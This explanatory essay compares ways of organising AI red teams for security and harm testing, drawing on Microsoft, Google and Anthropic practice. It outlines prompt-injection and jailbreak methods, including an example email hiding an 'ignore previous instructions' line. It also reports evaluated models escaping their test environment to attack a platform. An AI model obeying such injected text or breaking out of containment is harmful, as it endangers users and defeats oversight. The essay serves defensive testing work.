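# Organising AI red teams that test for both security flaws and harmful behaviour

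## What an AI red team tests and where the practice came from

An AI red team is a group that tries to make an artificial intelligence system fail, so that the people responsible for the system can repair it before the failure hurts anyone. Its members may act as attackers who want to steal data or misuse the system, or as users who ask an ordinary question and get a dangerous answer. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies, and the products that companies build on them, such as chatbots, search tools and agents that can send emails or make payments. The name and the method came from the armed forces by way of computer security, which explains some of the present disagreement about what the job includes.

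### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, instead credit the US military with coining the term, with red for the Soviet Union. The American practice took shape in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet side.

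Some of these efforts were closer to engineering reviews than to games. From the early 1970s, a US Navy programme looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American ballistic-missile submarines. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board review for the US Secretary of Defense, ranks that programme among the Defense Department's longest-running red teams. The board used the term broadly to include devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as teams that played an enemy, because all of them challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions.

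Red teams began targeting computer networks in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) sent them against classified systems. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes a famous later exercise from declassified documents. An NSA team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools freely available on the internet. It got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The team's chief targeting officer said afterwards that the defenders, or blue team, were on the run by the third day, and that the attackers had used only about 30 per cent of what they could have. The department set up its first joint cyber command the following year. A cyber red team in this tradition imitates real attackers against an organisation's computers, networks and staff. Its results are fairly easy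 to interpret because they show whether the team reached the files.

Machine-learning systems were a different sort of target. Researchers showed that they could alter a picture of a panda so that an image classifier, a program that sorts images into fixed categories, labelled it a gibbon. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team in 2018, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that industry was indifferent to the finding. His team built software, procedures and a catalogue of failures around attacks on machine-learning systems of that generation. When the team got early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in 2022, it found that none of this worked.

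A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and an attack succeeds when the label changes. A language model can accept and return almost any text, so somebody has to decide whether a given reply counts as a failure. The range of likely attackers also widened. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that curious users with time and imagination, rather than elite hackers, discovered many of the most significant attacks on language models.

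The practice then spread quickly. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government, an order that President Trump later revoked.

### Two kinds of failure in one product

Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website that answers questions about fares, looks up bookings and issues refunds.

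Security testing means looking for ways to steal or alter data, gain access, or disrupt a system. A security tester might pose as a passenger and try to make the assistant reveal someone else's booking or pay a refund that the airline does not owe.

Harm testing looks for outputs or behaviour that hurt people or society, with or without an attacker. Companies often call it responsible-AI testing. A harm tester might pose as a newly bereaved customer, ask the same assistant about fares, and check whether the answer is true.

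Air Canada's chatbot described a bereavement refund policy that did not exist, a customer relied on the answer, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. As CSO Online points out, nobody had hacked anything. A language model generates a reply that is plausible given its training and the conversation so far, but this process does not guarantee that the reply is accurate or suits the person reading it. Harm can therefore occur without an attack when someone acts on a bad answer.

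For this reason testers often use innocent questions. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, lists ordinary use among the most common scenarios, alongside deliberate misuse and attempts to get round safety filters. A tester might ask for health tips and see whether the system promotes an eating disorder. Ofcom cites a real case in which a Google search feature told users that eating rocks could be healthy. Siva Kumar adds the case of people who turn to an assistant in distress, such as after losing a pet or while feeling unwell. Because this case involves no adversary, the tester has to imitate the person at risk. A poorly tested system could deepen that person's distress or give bad medical advice.

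The two kinds of testing overlap. The airline's assistant might print another passenger's address in reply to an innocent question, which is a data leak with no attacker. A fraudster might use the assistant to draft convincing scam letters, which is deliberate misuse that breaches no system. Both kinds of failure can also arise outside the model. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises outside hackers to test products, compares the model to a car's engine and urges organisations to test the whole car, meaning the model together with the databases, customer records and payment systems connected to it.

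Specialists disagree on whether testing without an adversary counts as red teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants at its workshop on AI testing generally thought red teaming involved adversarial methods, but that some practitioners disagree because the term has come to cover safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker. Older military usage gives some support to the broader meaning, since the Defense Science Board's devil's advocates did not have to play an enemy. An organisation that prefers the narrow meaning still needs somebody to look for failures like Air Canada's.

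### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack are very common in this field. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt (the text a user enters) that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. This training makes refusal likely but not certain, and a request in an unfamiliar form may get through.

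Jailbreaks do not have to be technically sophisticated. When Siva Kumar's team searched the forums where people trade them, it found many in plain language and none of the character strings that researchers generate by algorithm. This is one company's observation, and it covers only what people shared openly, not what a well-funded attacker might keep private. People use jailbreaks to extract offensive or dangerous text, but the same team has also seen them used for security attacks, such as making a system delete tables from a database.

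In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, and the system follows them. The attacker need not interact with the assistant directly, and the person using it may be the victim. This works because the operator's rules, the user's question and the email all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text has the authority to direct it. If the airline's assistant reads complaint letters, for example, a letter could include a line addressed to the assistant. The assistant might then write a misleading summary or, if it can issue refunds, send money.

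### How red teaming differs from benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of test questions, so the results can be compared. In April 2024 MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, released a trial version of a safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and used another model to score the replies. A red team's results are not comparable in this way, because its testers adapt their prompts to what they find. If a misspelt word gets past a filter in the first hour, they can spend the afternoon trying other misspellings, and they may find a fault that no benchmark covers.

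In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an agreed computer system, usually after its owners' staff have been told. A cyber red team pursues a goal by any permitted route, which can include deceiving employees, and often doesn't warn the blue team. AI red teams borrow techniques from both, but their results are harder to reproduce. An attack that works on conventional software tends to keep working, whereas Sherrets says the same attack on a language model might succeed once, 10 times or 90 times in 100 attempts.

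Testers can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally. If each attempt is independent and has a 1 per cent chance of success, a tester who makes 100 attempts still has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing the attack work. Getting that chance down to 5 per cent takes about 300 attempts. In a product with a million users, the fault will appear regularly.

An audit compares an organisation's practices and records with a written standard. An auditor could confirm that the airline had run a red-team exercise and filed the results, but still not learn whether the assistant leaks bookings. Red teaming is limited too because, as CSET explains, it can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. A clean result applies only to one version of a system, under the conditions that one group thought to try.

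### The stages of an exercise

Ofcom divides an exercise into planning, testing, analysis and action. A somewhat finer division, into seven steps, shows where the work can go wrong.

The organisation first chooses which risks to test for. It can run an open-ended exercise, in which testers look for unexpected problems, or a targeted one based on past complaints, the company's own risk assessment or the law. The choice also depends on the likely users, because a chatbot popular with children needs different tests from one that serves accountants.

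Planning covers people, scenarios and limits. A team may combine software testers and security specialists with subject-matter experts, such as clinicians or child-safety workers, who can judge content that general testers cannot. Ofcom considers that one person looking at a few harms can run a useful exercise, while Meta used 350 people to test its Llama 2 model. The team also needs rules of engagement, which are written limits on what testers may attack, access and do. For the airline, these might forbid testers from opening real passengers' records. Some limits come from criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material is an offence in the UK, so firms there cannot directly test whether a model will produce it.

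During testing, people or software enter prompts, watch the replies and adjust. Someone then has to judge each reply. The simplest scheme marks it safe or unsafe, but ActiveFence, a company that tests models for others, has used a five-point scale that separates a real refusal from a reply in which the model failed to understand the request. The company reasons that a model that avoids complying only because it is confused may comply once it becomes more capable. Teams often use these judgments to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that they count as successful.

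A red team's report should let other people reproduce each failure and decide how urgent it is. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less inclined to fix a fault that appears only after 20 or more exchanges, since ordinary users seldom go that far. A determined attacker might go that far, so the same finding can look minor to a harm tester and serious to a security tester.

Fixing flaws is a separate job from finding them. Developers can retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or hold back a release, as OpenAI did when it restricted access to Voice Engine, its voice-imitation system. Experts interviewed by Ofcom said some firms skip this step in their eagerness to launch. The last step is to retest. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track every issue and verify that each repair has not introduced a new problem. For instance, a filter that stops the airline's assistant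 from discussing death would also stop it from helping the bereaved.

An organisation that runs this cycle has to decide whether a central team, the staff who build each product, or outsiders will do the testing. It also has to decide whether the same people will look for both security flaws and harms. Microsoft's AI red team looks for both and now includes a psychologist and a linguist, while Google Cloud describes a Google team with the AI expertise to carry out complex technical attacks modelled on those its threat-intelligence staff see. Finally, the organisation has to decide how far to rely on automated red teaming, which uses software, usually another language model, to write attacks, run them or score the replies. Each choice constrains the others. For example, a clinician can judge whether a reply would endanger someone in distress, but can't read the hundred thousand replies that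 an automated attacker might collect overnight.

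## The case for one team that tests both security and harm

Microsoft gives both jobs to its AI Red Team, which it describes as one of the first in the industry to cover security and responsible AI together. The argument for a single team is that the same trick can cause a data leak in one product and a dangerous answer in another, and fixing one failure can cause the other. Testers who see only one kind of failure are likely to miss these connections.

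### How a security team took on harm testing

Microsoft and Siva Kumar both date the company's AI red team to 2018, although CSO Online puts the launch in 2019. The team grew out of red teams that Microsoft already ran. Its first members looked for conventional software flaws and for ways to fool classifiers, according to the team's own report, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

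In the same period Forough Poursabzi, now a programme manager in Aether, Microsoft's AI ethics group, was leading researchers from around the company who were studying whether generative systems could harm people. Such harm could come from deliberate misuse or from flaws that developers had overlooked in training and evaluation. Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 feature on Microsoft's news site, reports that the two groups soon decided they would be stronger together and formed a broader team to assess both kinds of risk side by side.

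The team's work changed more gradually. In 2021 the team still concentrated on application security. Since then it has increasingly looked for harmful output as well, while still looking for stolen data and leaked passwords.

Siva Kumar told Ray that security and responsible AI are two sides of the same coin, and that a company needs a "universal, one-stop-shop look at all the risks" before a customer gets the product. The team's cases show some of what this slogan means in practice.

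### Failures that cross the line

In one operation the team stole private user data from an AI application. The testers first used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to identify some of the system's internal functions. Another injection made the system write a script that ran those functions, and the testers executed it to extract the data. This was a security breach, but its first step exploited a gap in safety evaluation, which developers do mostly in English. People who test for harm in a product sold in many countries also need to know about that gap. If the linguists and hackers had worked in separate departments, someone would have had to recognise the need to bring them together.

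Security techniques are also useful for finding harms. The team tested whether a model that accepts both pictures and text would help with illegal activities. It usually refused typed requests, but it often complied when testers overlaid the same sort of instruction on an image as visible text. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify this as prompt injection, a security technique, although the result was harmful content and nobody's data was at risk.

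Some failures don't clearly belong to either security or harm testing. To find out whether a leading language model could run scams, testers wrote a prompt that assured it no one would be harmed and explained several methods of persuasion. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim. The model's safety training was too weak to prevent this. The scammer is a real adversary, which makes this look like security work, but the scammer doesn't break into any system, and the harm is that a person loses their savings. Two specialist teams would first have to settle which of them was responsible for the problem, and there is a fair chance that each would assume the other was.

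A joint team can also check whether a failure needs an attacker, by testing the same product as both an attacker and an ordinary user. A chatbot that describes methods of self-harm after an hour of clever prompting has a fault, but the fault is much more urgent if a teenager gets the same text by asking an innocent question. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the innocent case probably worse, and complain that most research on AI safety overlooks it because it assumes hostile intent.

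Skilled testers are also scarce, as Ray notes, and the same skill can expose both security flaws and harmful behaviour. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, has a background in cognitive neuroscience. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she compares attacking a chat system to social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving something away. In both cases, the attacker looks for weaknesses in how the target responds to language. A tester who is good at this can use it to extract a password or a recipe for poison.

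### Who is on the team

The team's security engineers now work alongside specialists from other fields. By 2024 the team had a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and by June 2026 it also had a bioweapons specialist. It has bioweapons expertise because Microsoft checks models for what it calls dangerous capabilities before release. In SC Media, Siva Kumar gives the example of a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. A security engineer could probably get a model to produce such a recipe but would not know whether it would work.

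The team's members speak 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and 95 per cent speak more than one. Siva Kumar wants testers who know a region's culture from the inside, since an outsider may not recognise an insult or a political smear. Only testing can show how much this matters for a given model. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the developers had done the final stage of training only in English, the models' refusals and their resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Those three languages all have plenty of text for a model to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave the question open for languages that have little.

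The team is separate from the people who build the products. Builders know how they meant customers to use an assistant, which makes it harder for them to imagine other uses, and they have a launch date to meet. Independence is just as useful for harm testing as for security testing, but two independent teams would have the same advantage, so it doesn't require one team to do both.

Even this mixture of people lacks some of the expertise it needs. In several operations the testers found content that neither they nor a judge model (a language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure) could evaluate, so they brought in subject-matter experts. To test how chatbots treat people in distress, they have worked with colleagues at Microsoft Research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines. The guidelines describe the scenario to act out, give examples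 of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible effects on the user by severity. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, which announced a network of outside testers called the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, accepts that no single internal team can fully replicate the expertise that many of the highest-risk failures demand. The one-team view is therefore defensible in a fairly modest form, in which one group takes responsibility for the whole search and recognises when it needs help.

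### One scheme for describing a failure

Hackers and psychologists need a common way to record problems if they are to work from the same list. Microsoft's team uses a scheme with five main parts.

- **System:** the model or complete product under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the tester imitates, who may be a scammer or a typical user.
- **Tactics and techniques:** the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the methods used at each stage, such as a jailbreak. The team also records a procedure, meaning the exact steps that reproduce the failure.
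- **Weakness:** the flaw in the system that makes the failure possible.
- **Impact:** what happens as a result, such as stolen data or a reply that encourages self-harm.

Where it can, the team takes its tactics and techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on conventional computing, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes both. Impacts fall under security or safety, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps define the safety categories. A single failure may involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts.

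The scheme suits harm testing because the tester has to describe the actor, including who the person is and what they want. A conventional security report assumes an attacker, but here the actor can be "an ordinary customer with a question".

Impact is last in the scheme because it happens last, but the team starts planning its operations there. It asks what real-world damage could follow, then works backwards to the ways somebody might cause it. Starting with a favourite attack technique tends to produce findings that have little to do with real risks, although it would be easier.

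To identify likely impacts, the testers consider what the system can do and where people will use it. Capability matters because some attacks work only on capable models. For example, a large model may decode and follow a malicious request written in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Testing a small model this way would waste time because it can't decode the request. The setting matters because a mistake could do far more damage when the model summarises patients' records for a hospital than when it helps a novelist with a plot.

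Planning from impact also helps a joint team because the question "what is the worst thing this product could do to someone?" doesn't presuppose a hack or a mistake. A team that starts from its own speciality excludes some of the answers from the start. Westerhoff says the task for every product is to find the critical weakness that would affect people most and test whether it can really happen.

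### Two findings about one email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer attacks the assistant with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The table below lists that attack next to a harm finding about the same assistant. The harm finding is invented for illustration, as are the delivery notice and the numbers in the security finding.

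| Part of the scheme | Security finding | Harm finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | The same assistant |
| Actor | A scammer who sends the user an email | A patient who asks for a summary of the day's messages |
| Tactics and techniques | Prompt injection hidden in the email | None: ordinary use |
| Procedure | Send a delivery notice with a hidden line that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a link. Request 50 summaries. The link appears in 9. | Send a clinic's message that tells the patient to stop the old tablets before starting the new ones. Request 50 summaries. In 3, the instruction to stop is missing. |
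| Weakness | The model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from text in an email | The model drops conditions when it shortens medical advice |
| Impact | The user clicks, and the link installs malware or sends data to the scammer | The patient takes both medicines and falls ill |

Having one team handle both problems is useful because a fix for one can worsen the other. An obvious fix for the scam is to make the assistant disregard any instructions it finds in an email. But the clinic's message consists of instructions, so a crude version of this fix would make the assistant more likely to leave out the warning about the old tablets. A security team working alone might apply the fix, see the link disappear from the next 50 summaries and close the case. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models across a wide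 range of harms.

A shared record also helps with priorities. Microsoft has a common severity scale, known internally as a bug bar, for security vulnerabilities and harmful content in its AI products. If only one engineer is free this week, a manager can compare the scam link with the clinic's message on one list. This works only if "severe" means roughly the same thing for security flaws and harmful behaviour, which is not easy to arrange.

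The scheme also shows its origins in security. When Bullwinkel and colleagues record their own test of how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, they list "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics and role-playing as the technique. A person who confides thoughts of self-harm to a chatbot isn't evading any defence, and only the tester is playing a role, so the entry describes the test rather than the failure. This won't mislead a reader who has the whole case, but someone who later used the records to count evasion attacks would include a case that had no attacker.

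### The team's record, and its size in 2026

From 2021 to October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some products were models, which customers typically reach through a cloud service. The others were systems that include a model, such as copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants), plugins and features of existing applications. An attack that works on a model alone may fail against a system with filters around the model.

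Most of that work was probably recent. Microsoft's 2025 transparency report gave a figure of 67 operations for 2024, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. If the two counts use the same definition, the team ran many more operations in 2024 than in the previous three years combined. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), it ran more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. It also developed expertise in newer attacks such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates an assistant into storing false information.

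These numbers show that a joint team can operate at the scale of a very large company, but not that it finds more than two separate teams would. Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to the joint team whose findings they describe, and they have no comparison group. The counts also leave out how many failures each operation found and how serious they were. The strongest support for a joint team is still the casework, which shows why particular findings needed knowledge of both security and harm.

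One team can also test only so many products. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. In the record to October 2024, its AI Red Team covered about five products for every four operations. At that rate, 100 operations a year would cover around 125 products, or about one in twenty of those reviewed. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and a small feature may not count as a product, but the great majority of what Microsoft releases can't have gone through the team. The company reserves it for novel technologies and high-impact uses, and otherwise relies on assessments by product teams and on central measurement. An organisation that set up only a red team would therefore be adopting a small part of Microsoft's system.

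### From finding to repair

The AI Red Team identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the staff and budget for them. Ray says the red team first passes an issue to Microsoft's Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how large a threat it is before other groups address it. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Westerhoff compares her team to an indicator light on a car, measurement to the full workup that follows, and the product team to the mechanic. Engineers who look after Microsoft's shared platforms also build defences that protect many products.

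For the email assistant, the red team might hand over the delivery notice and the steps that reproduce the attack. The measurement team would then write several hundred variations, with different senders, wording and hiding places, and calculate how often the assistant shows a malicious link. The product team would then know whether the weakness affects one summary in five or one in 5,000, and would have a baseline for checking the repair.

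SecurityBrief describes a Microsoft tool named RAMPART that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, so developers can rerun an old attack whenever they change the product. Microsoft reports that the developers of Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on the web for a user, listed the risks of prompt injection and loss of privacy, had testers try realistic attacks, and added several layers of protection before launching the feature as a preview. Users can watch what it does and take over.

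At Microsoft, one team searches for both kinds of failure, but other people measure the failures and still others repair them. Nobody needs to be expert in hacking, psychology, statistics and software repair at once, which weakens one possible objection to the joint model. But much of the benefit then depends on what other teams do with the red team's report. In the example of the clinic's message, the red team can notice that a repair for the scam would make the medical summaries worse, but the product team has to act on the warning.

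### The argument for merging AI and cyber red teams

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose a different merger in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper written mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that the two communities should combine. This could mean adding AI experts to cyber red teams or security experts to AI red teams.

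The main argument for a single team is that attackers take the easiest route. A self-driving car or a customer-service agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. A thief who wants customer records will use a prompt injection if that is easiest, and a badly configured server if it isn't. Testers who examine only the model, or only the software around it, are therefore not imitating a real attacker. The parts can also be sound individually but fail in combination, so a product may be unsafe even if separate teams find no problems in the parts they test.

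To show how far apart the two communities are, Sinha and colleagues compare which stages of an exercise are covered in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, all from an earlier literature review. The cyber papers covered the stages much better. No AI paper reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for ways in, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. However, all the AI papers involved an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did.

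This contrast is between publications, which may be a poor guide to what working teams do. An academic who tests jailbreaks on a public chatbot has no client to agree terms with and no network to scan. Microsoft's AI Red Team does not fit the pattern, since one of its published cases began with a scan of a video-processing service and went on to exploit an outdated component. The figures are good evidence that the two groups of researchers rarely build on each other's work, but much weaker evidence that companies' AI red teams neglect ordinary security.

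Sinha and colleagues are more persuasive on what each side could teach the other. Cyber red teams have decades of practice with written rules of engagement, profiles of realistic attackers and coordinated disclosure, an orderly way of telling everyone affected about a flaw before it becomes public. AI testers often lack these habits. In one case, researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw, and Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers often count an attack as a success without checking whether the attacker could have found the same information through a web search.

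AI specialists know about failures that security teams are not used to. A security team can often close a hole in conventional software with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop doctored images from fooling classifiers, with little progress. Security has a few comparable problems, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors that nobody can fully patch. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues want teams to treat prompt injection and similar weaknesses the same way and to design products that stay safe when the model fails.

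Sinha and colleagues also argue against treating AI as a field apart. Some specialists believe that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and its own reward schemes for people who report flaws. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are the same in kind even if the systems are not, because an attacker doesn't care which sort of component fails. They point out that cyber red teaming has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices. These precedents are relevant, but they all involved new places for attackers to break in, and none required a security team to judge whether a sentence was cruel.

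### Does that argument extend to harm testing?

Sinha and colleagues' main argument holds only in part, because it depends on their view that imitating adversaries is the defining feature of red teaming. It works well for misuse. Someone who wants help to build a weapon will also take the easiest route, whether that is a jailbreak, a stolen password or a less careful competitor's model, so a team that understands all of these will judge the danger better. The argument doesn't apply to a case like Air Canada's, because the customer who asked about bereavement fares wasn't looking for a weak point.

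Their practical advice makes testing for harm to people optional. They recognise that AI systems carry social and psychological risks beyond the normal scope of cybersecurity, which mostly concerns damage to organisations. But they recommend that the cyber red team consult psychologists or sociologists only if the goals of an exercise include such risks, or chemists and virologists if the concern is weapons. These experts advise the security team from outside, whereas at Microsoft some such experts are on the team and help choose what it looks for. The difference matters most during planning, because a consultant who arrives after a security team has set the goals can't easily point out that it has forgotten the bereaved customer.

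Some of the reasoning also applies to harm that involves no attacker. Wrong answers can come from how components interact, such as when an accurate model retrieves an out-of-date refund policy from a database. Harm testers need written limits, reproducible reports and an agreed route for disclosure as much as security testers do. These are reasons for harm testers to borrow security methods, but not for putting everyone in one team.

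In the Carnegie Mellon proposal, Sinha and colleagues argue for merging AI and cyber red teams, and hardly argue for joining harm testing to AI security. Microsoft has done nearly the reverse, joining harm testing to AI security but keeping its AI and cyber red teams separate as of June 2026. Pete Bryan, the AI Red Team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams were still separate organisations, though they worked together more and more closely. He expects agents to bring them closer still, because an agent has all the security risks of traditional software along with the security and safety risks of AI, and neither team can deal with that combination alone. For example, an email assistant that can send messages and pay invoices could follow the scammer's hidden instruction itself. A cyber red team knows how to examine the assistant's permissions, and an AI red team knows how to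 mislead its model.

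## The case for separate specialist teams

Google also expects attackers to take the easiest route, but it divides the testing among several groups. Its AI Red Team imitates people who attack AI systems. A conventional red team breaks into networks, testers in the Trust and Safety department look for abusive uses of Google's products, and researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, study new kinds of attack. The case for this division is that breaking into a network and recognising the early signs of child grooming are both difficult, and very few people are good at both, so specialists should work in their own teams and share their findings.

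### How Google's teams work together

The fullest account is in *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). Fabian directs red teaming at Google. The company's AI Red Team starts an exercise by choosing an attacker, such as a foreign government, a criminal gang or a malicious employee, and deciding what that attacker can do and wants. The testers then work out the steps the attacker would take. They read current research and track where Google is adding AI to its products so that they can concentrate on realistic attacks.

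Fabian and Rosenblatt think a model on its own is an unattractive target, unless someone wants to steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. Most security problems appear when Google builds the model into a product that holds private documents or can take actions such as unlocking a front door.

Some attacks on AI first require access to a company's internal systems. To poison a model, for example, testers must reach the machines that store its training data so they can insert bad examples. At Google, the conventional red team can break into one internal system, move from there to others and get the AI Red Team into position to tamper with the data. Together, the teams can carry out a realistic attack from beginning to end, and neither has to learn all of the other's skills.

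Not every system needs both kinds of red teaming. In a 2023 DEF CON talk, preserved as slides in AI Village's *A day in the life of AI red teaming*, Google staff thought a conventional red team might be enough for a machine-learning service that other software calls through an interface. For a product with a built-in model, they wanted conventional red teaming, machine-learning red teaming and adversarial testing together.

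Harm testing has its own specialists. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Its members simulate how malicious people might misuse a product, in areas such as child safety. The team was new when Google recruited for it in 2024, and it belonged to Trust and Safety. Its exercise count can't usefully be compared with the number of operations Microsoft's joint team ran in 2025, which was less than a third as high, because exercises and operations may take very different amounts of time.

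Even within harm testing, Google has more than one group. A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of product, such as advanced agents. Google DeepMind's 2025 job advertisement *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* describes a further programme that looks for emerging risks in the laboratory's most advanced models. Google also divides approval between a forum at Google DeepMind, which approves the release of models, and other reviewers, who examine the many applications that use them.

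The AI Red Team uses findings from the content testers and research from Google DeepMind to keep its scenarios up to date. After an exercise, it shares a written account of the attack with the relevant teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe joint operations with the conventional red team, but only this exchange of information with the content testers. Exchanging information is enough when a finding fits one team's job, but it is less useful for a failure that appears only when two kinds of tester work on the same product at once.

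### Google's rules of engagement

Google's testers have few limits on what they can target among the systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages, but their methods are strictly limited. They can't coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. They never access real customer data, even if they find a flaw that would expose it, and instead create synthetic accounts to attack.

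Testers must also keep a detailed log of everything they do. Auditors can use the log to trace the testers' actions, which protects live systems and protects the testers if someone later asks who caused a problem. The log also helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare notes on what the blue team detected and missed.

Google wrote these rules for people who imitate attackers, and harm testers would have to adapt some of them.

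The ownership rule carries over almost unchanged, and agents make it more important. A tester who asks a chatbot for cruel jokes affects nobody else, but an agent asked to harass someone online could harass a stranger. Google has built a sandbox, a closed imitation of the online world, to test risky agent behaviour without exposing the public web. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the technology news site TNW, reports that models under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A written rule binds only the testers, so anyone who tests an agent for harm also needs a technical barrier.

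The ban on customer data is harder to adopt. A security tester loses little by attacking a synthetic account, because the access controls are the same whoever owns the files. But an invented person in distress may not write like a real one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports how the model handled difficult requests, some of which came from real use of the company's products. Using real requests makes a test more realistic, but it requires privacy safeguards that Google's rule makes unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, for long conversations, internal policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model then plays the part.

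The rule against threats and bribes protects people, such as an employee whom a red team might otherwise blackmail for a password. Harm testers can freely threaten or flatter a model, and NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists argument and manipulation among the standard techniques. In harm testing, the people most at risk are the testers. Google DeepMind warned applicants for its red-teaming job that they might see graphic and upsetting material. A harm team's rules should therefore limit what its members have to look at, which Fabian and Rosenblatt's list doesn't cover.

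Both kinds of tester need a log, but fewer people should be able to read the log of a successful harm test, because it may contain working instructions for a weapon. Comparing the log with the blue team's records makes sense only if somebody is defending the product during the test. On a live product, the staff who watch for abusive accounts do the blue team's job. They need to know which alarming conversations came from testers, and which of those their filters missed.

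### How Anthropic divides the work

The name of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gives a poor idea of its job. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic says the group investigates the full extent of what AI systems can do and what this means for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) says he and his colleagues ask questions such as whether models can design bioweapons, run massive cyberattacks or fly drones. A team could answer all these questions about a model's abilities without learning whether a customer-service assistant leaks bookings.

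The team's place in the company is unusual too. Heaton described it as part of both the policy and research organisations. In a 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic calls it a small technical research team within Policy that would focus that year on highly autonomous and self-improving systems. Part of its purpose is to produce evidence for officials who make national security decisions, which helps explain why it isn't in a product or security department.

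Other staff do work that many companies would call red teaming. Anthropic's Safeguards organisation builds protective mechanisms and maintains the policies that users must follow. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team to work closely with it on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming and ways of monitoring models. The monitoring covers misuse by people and misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

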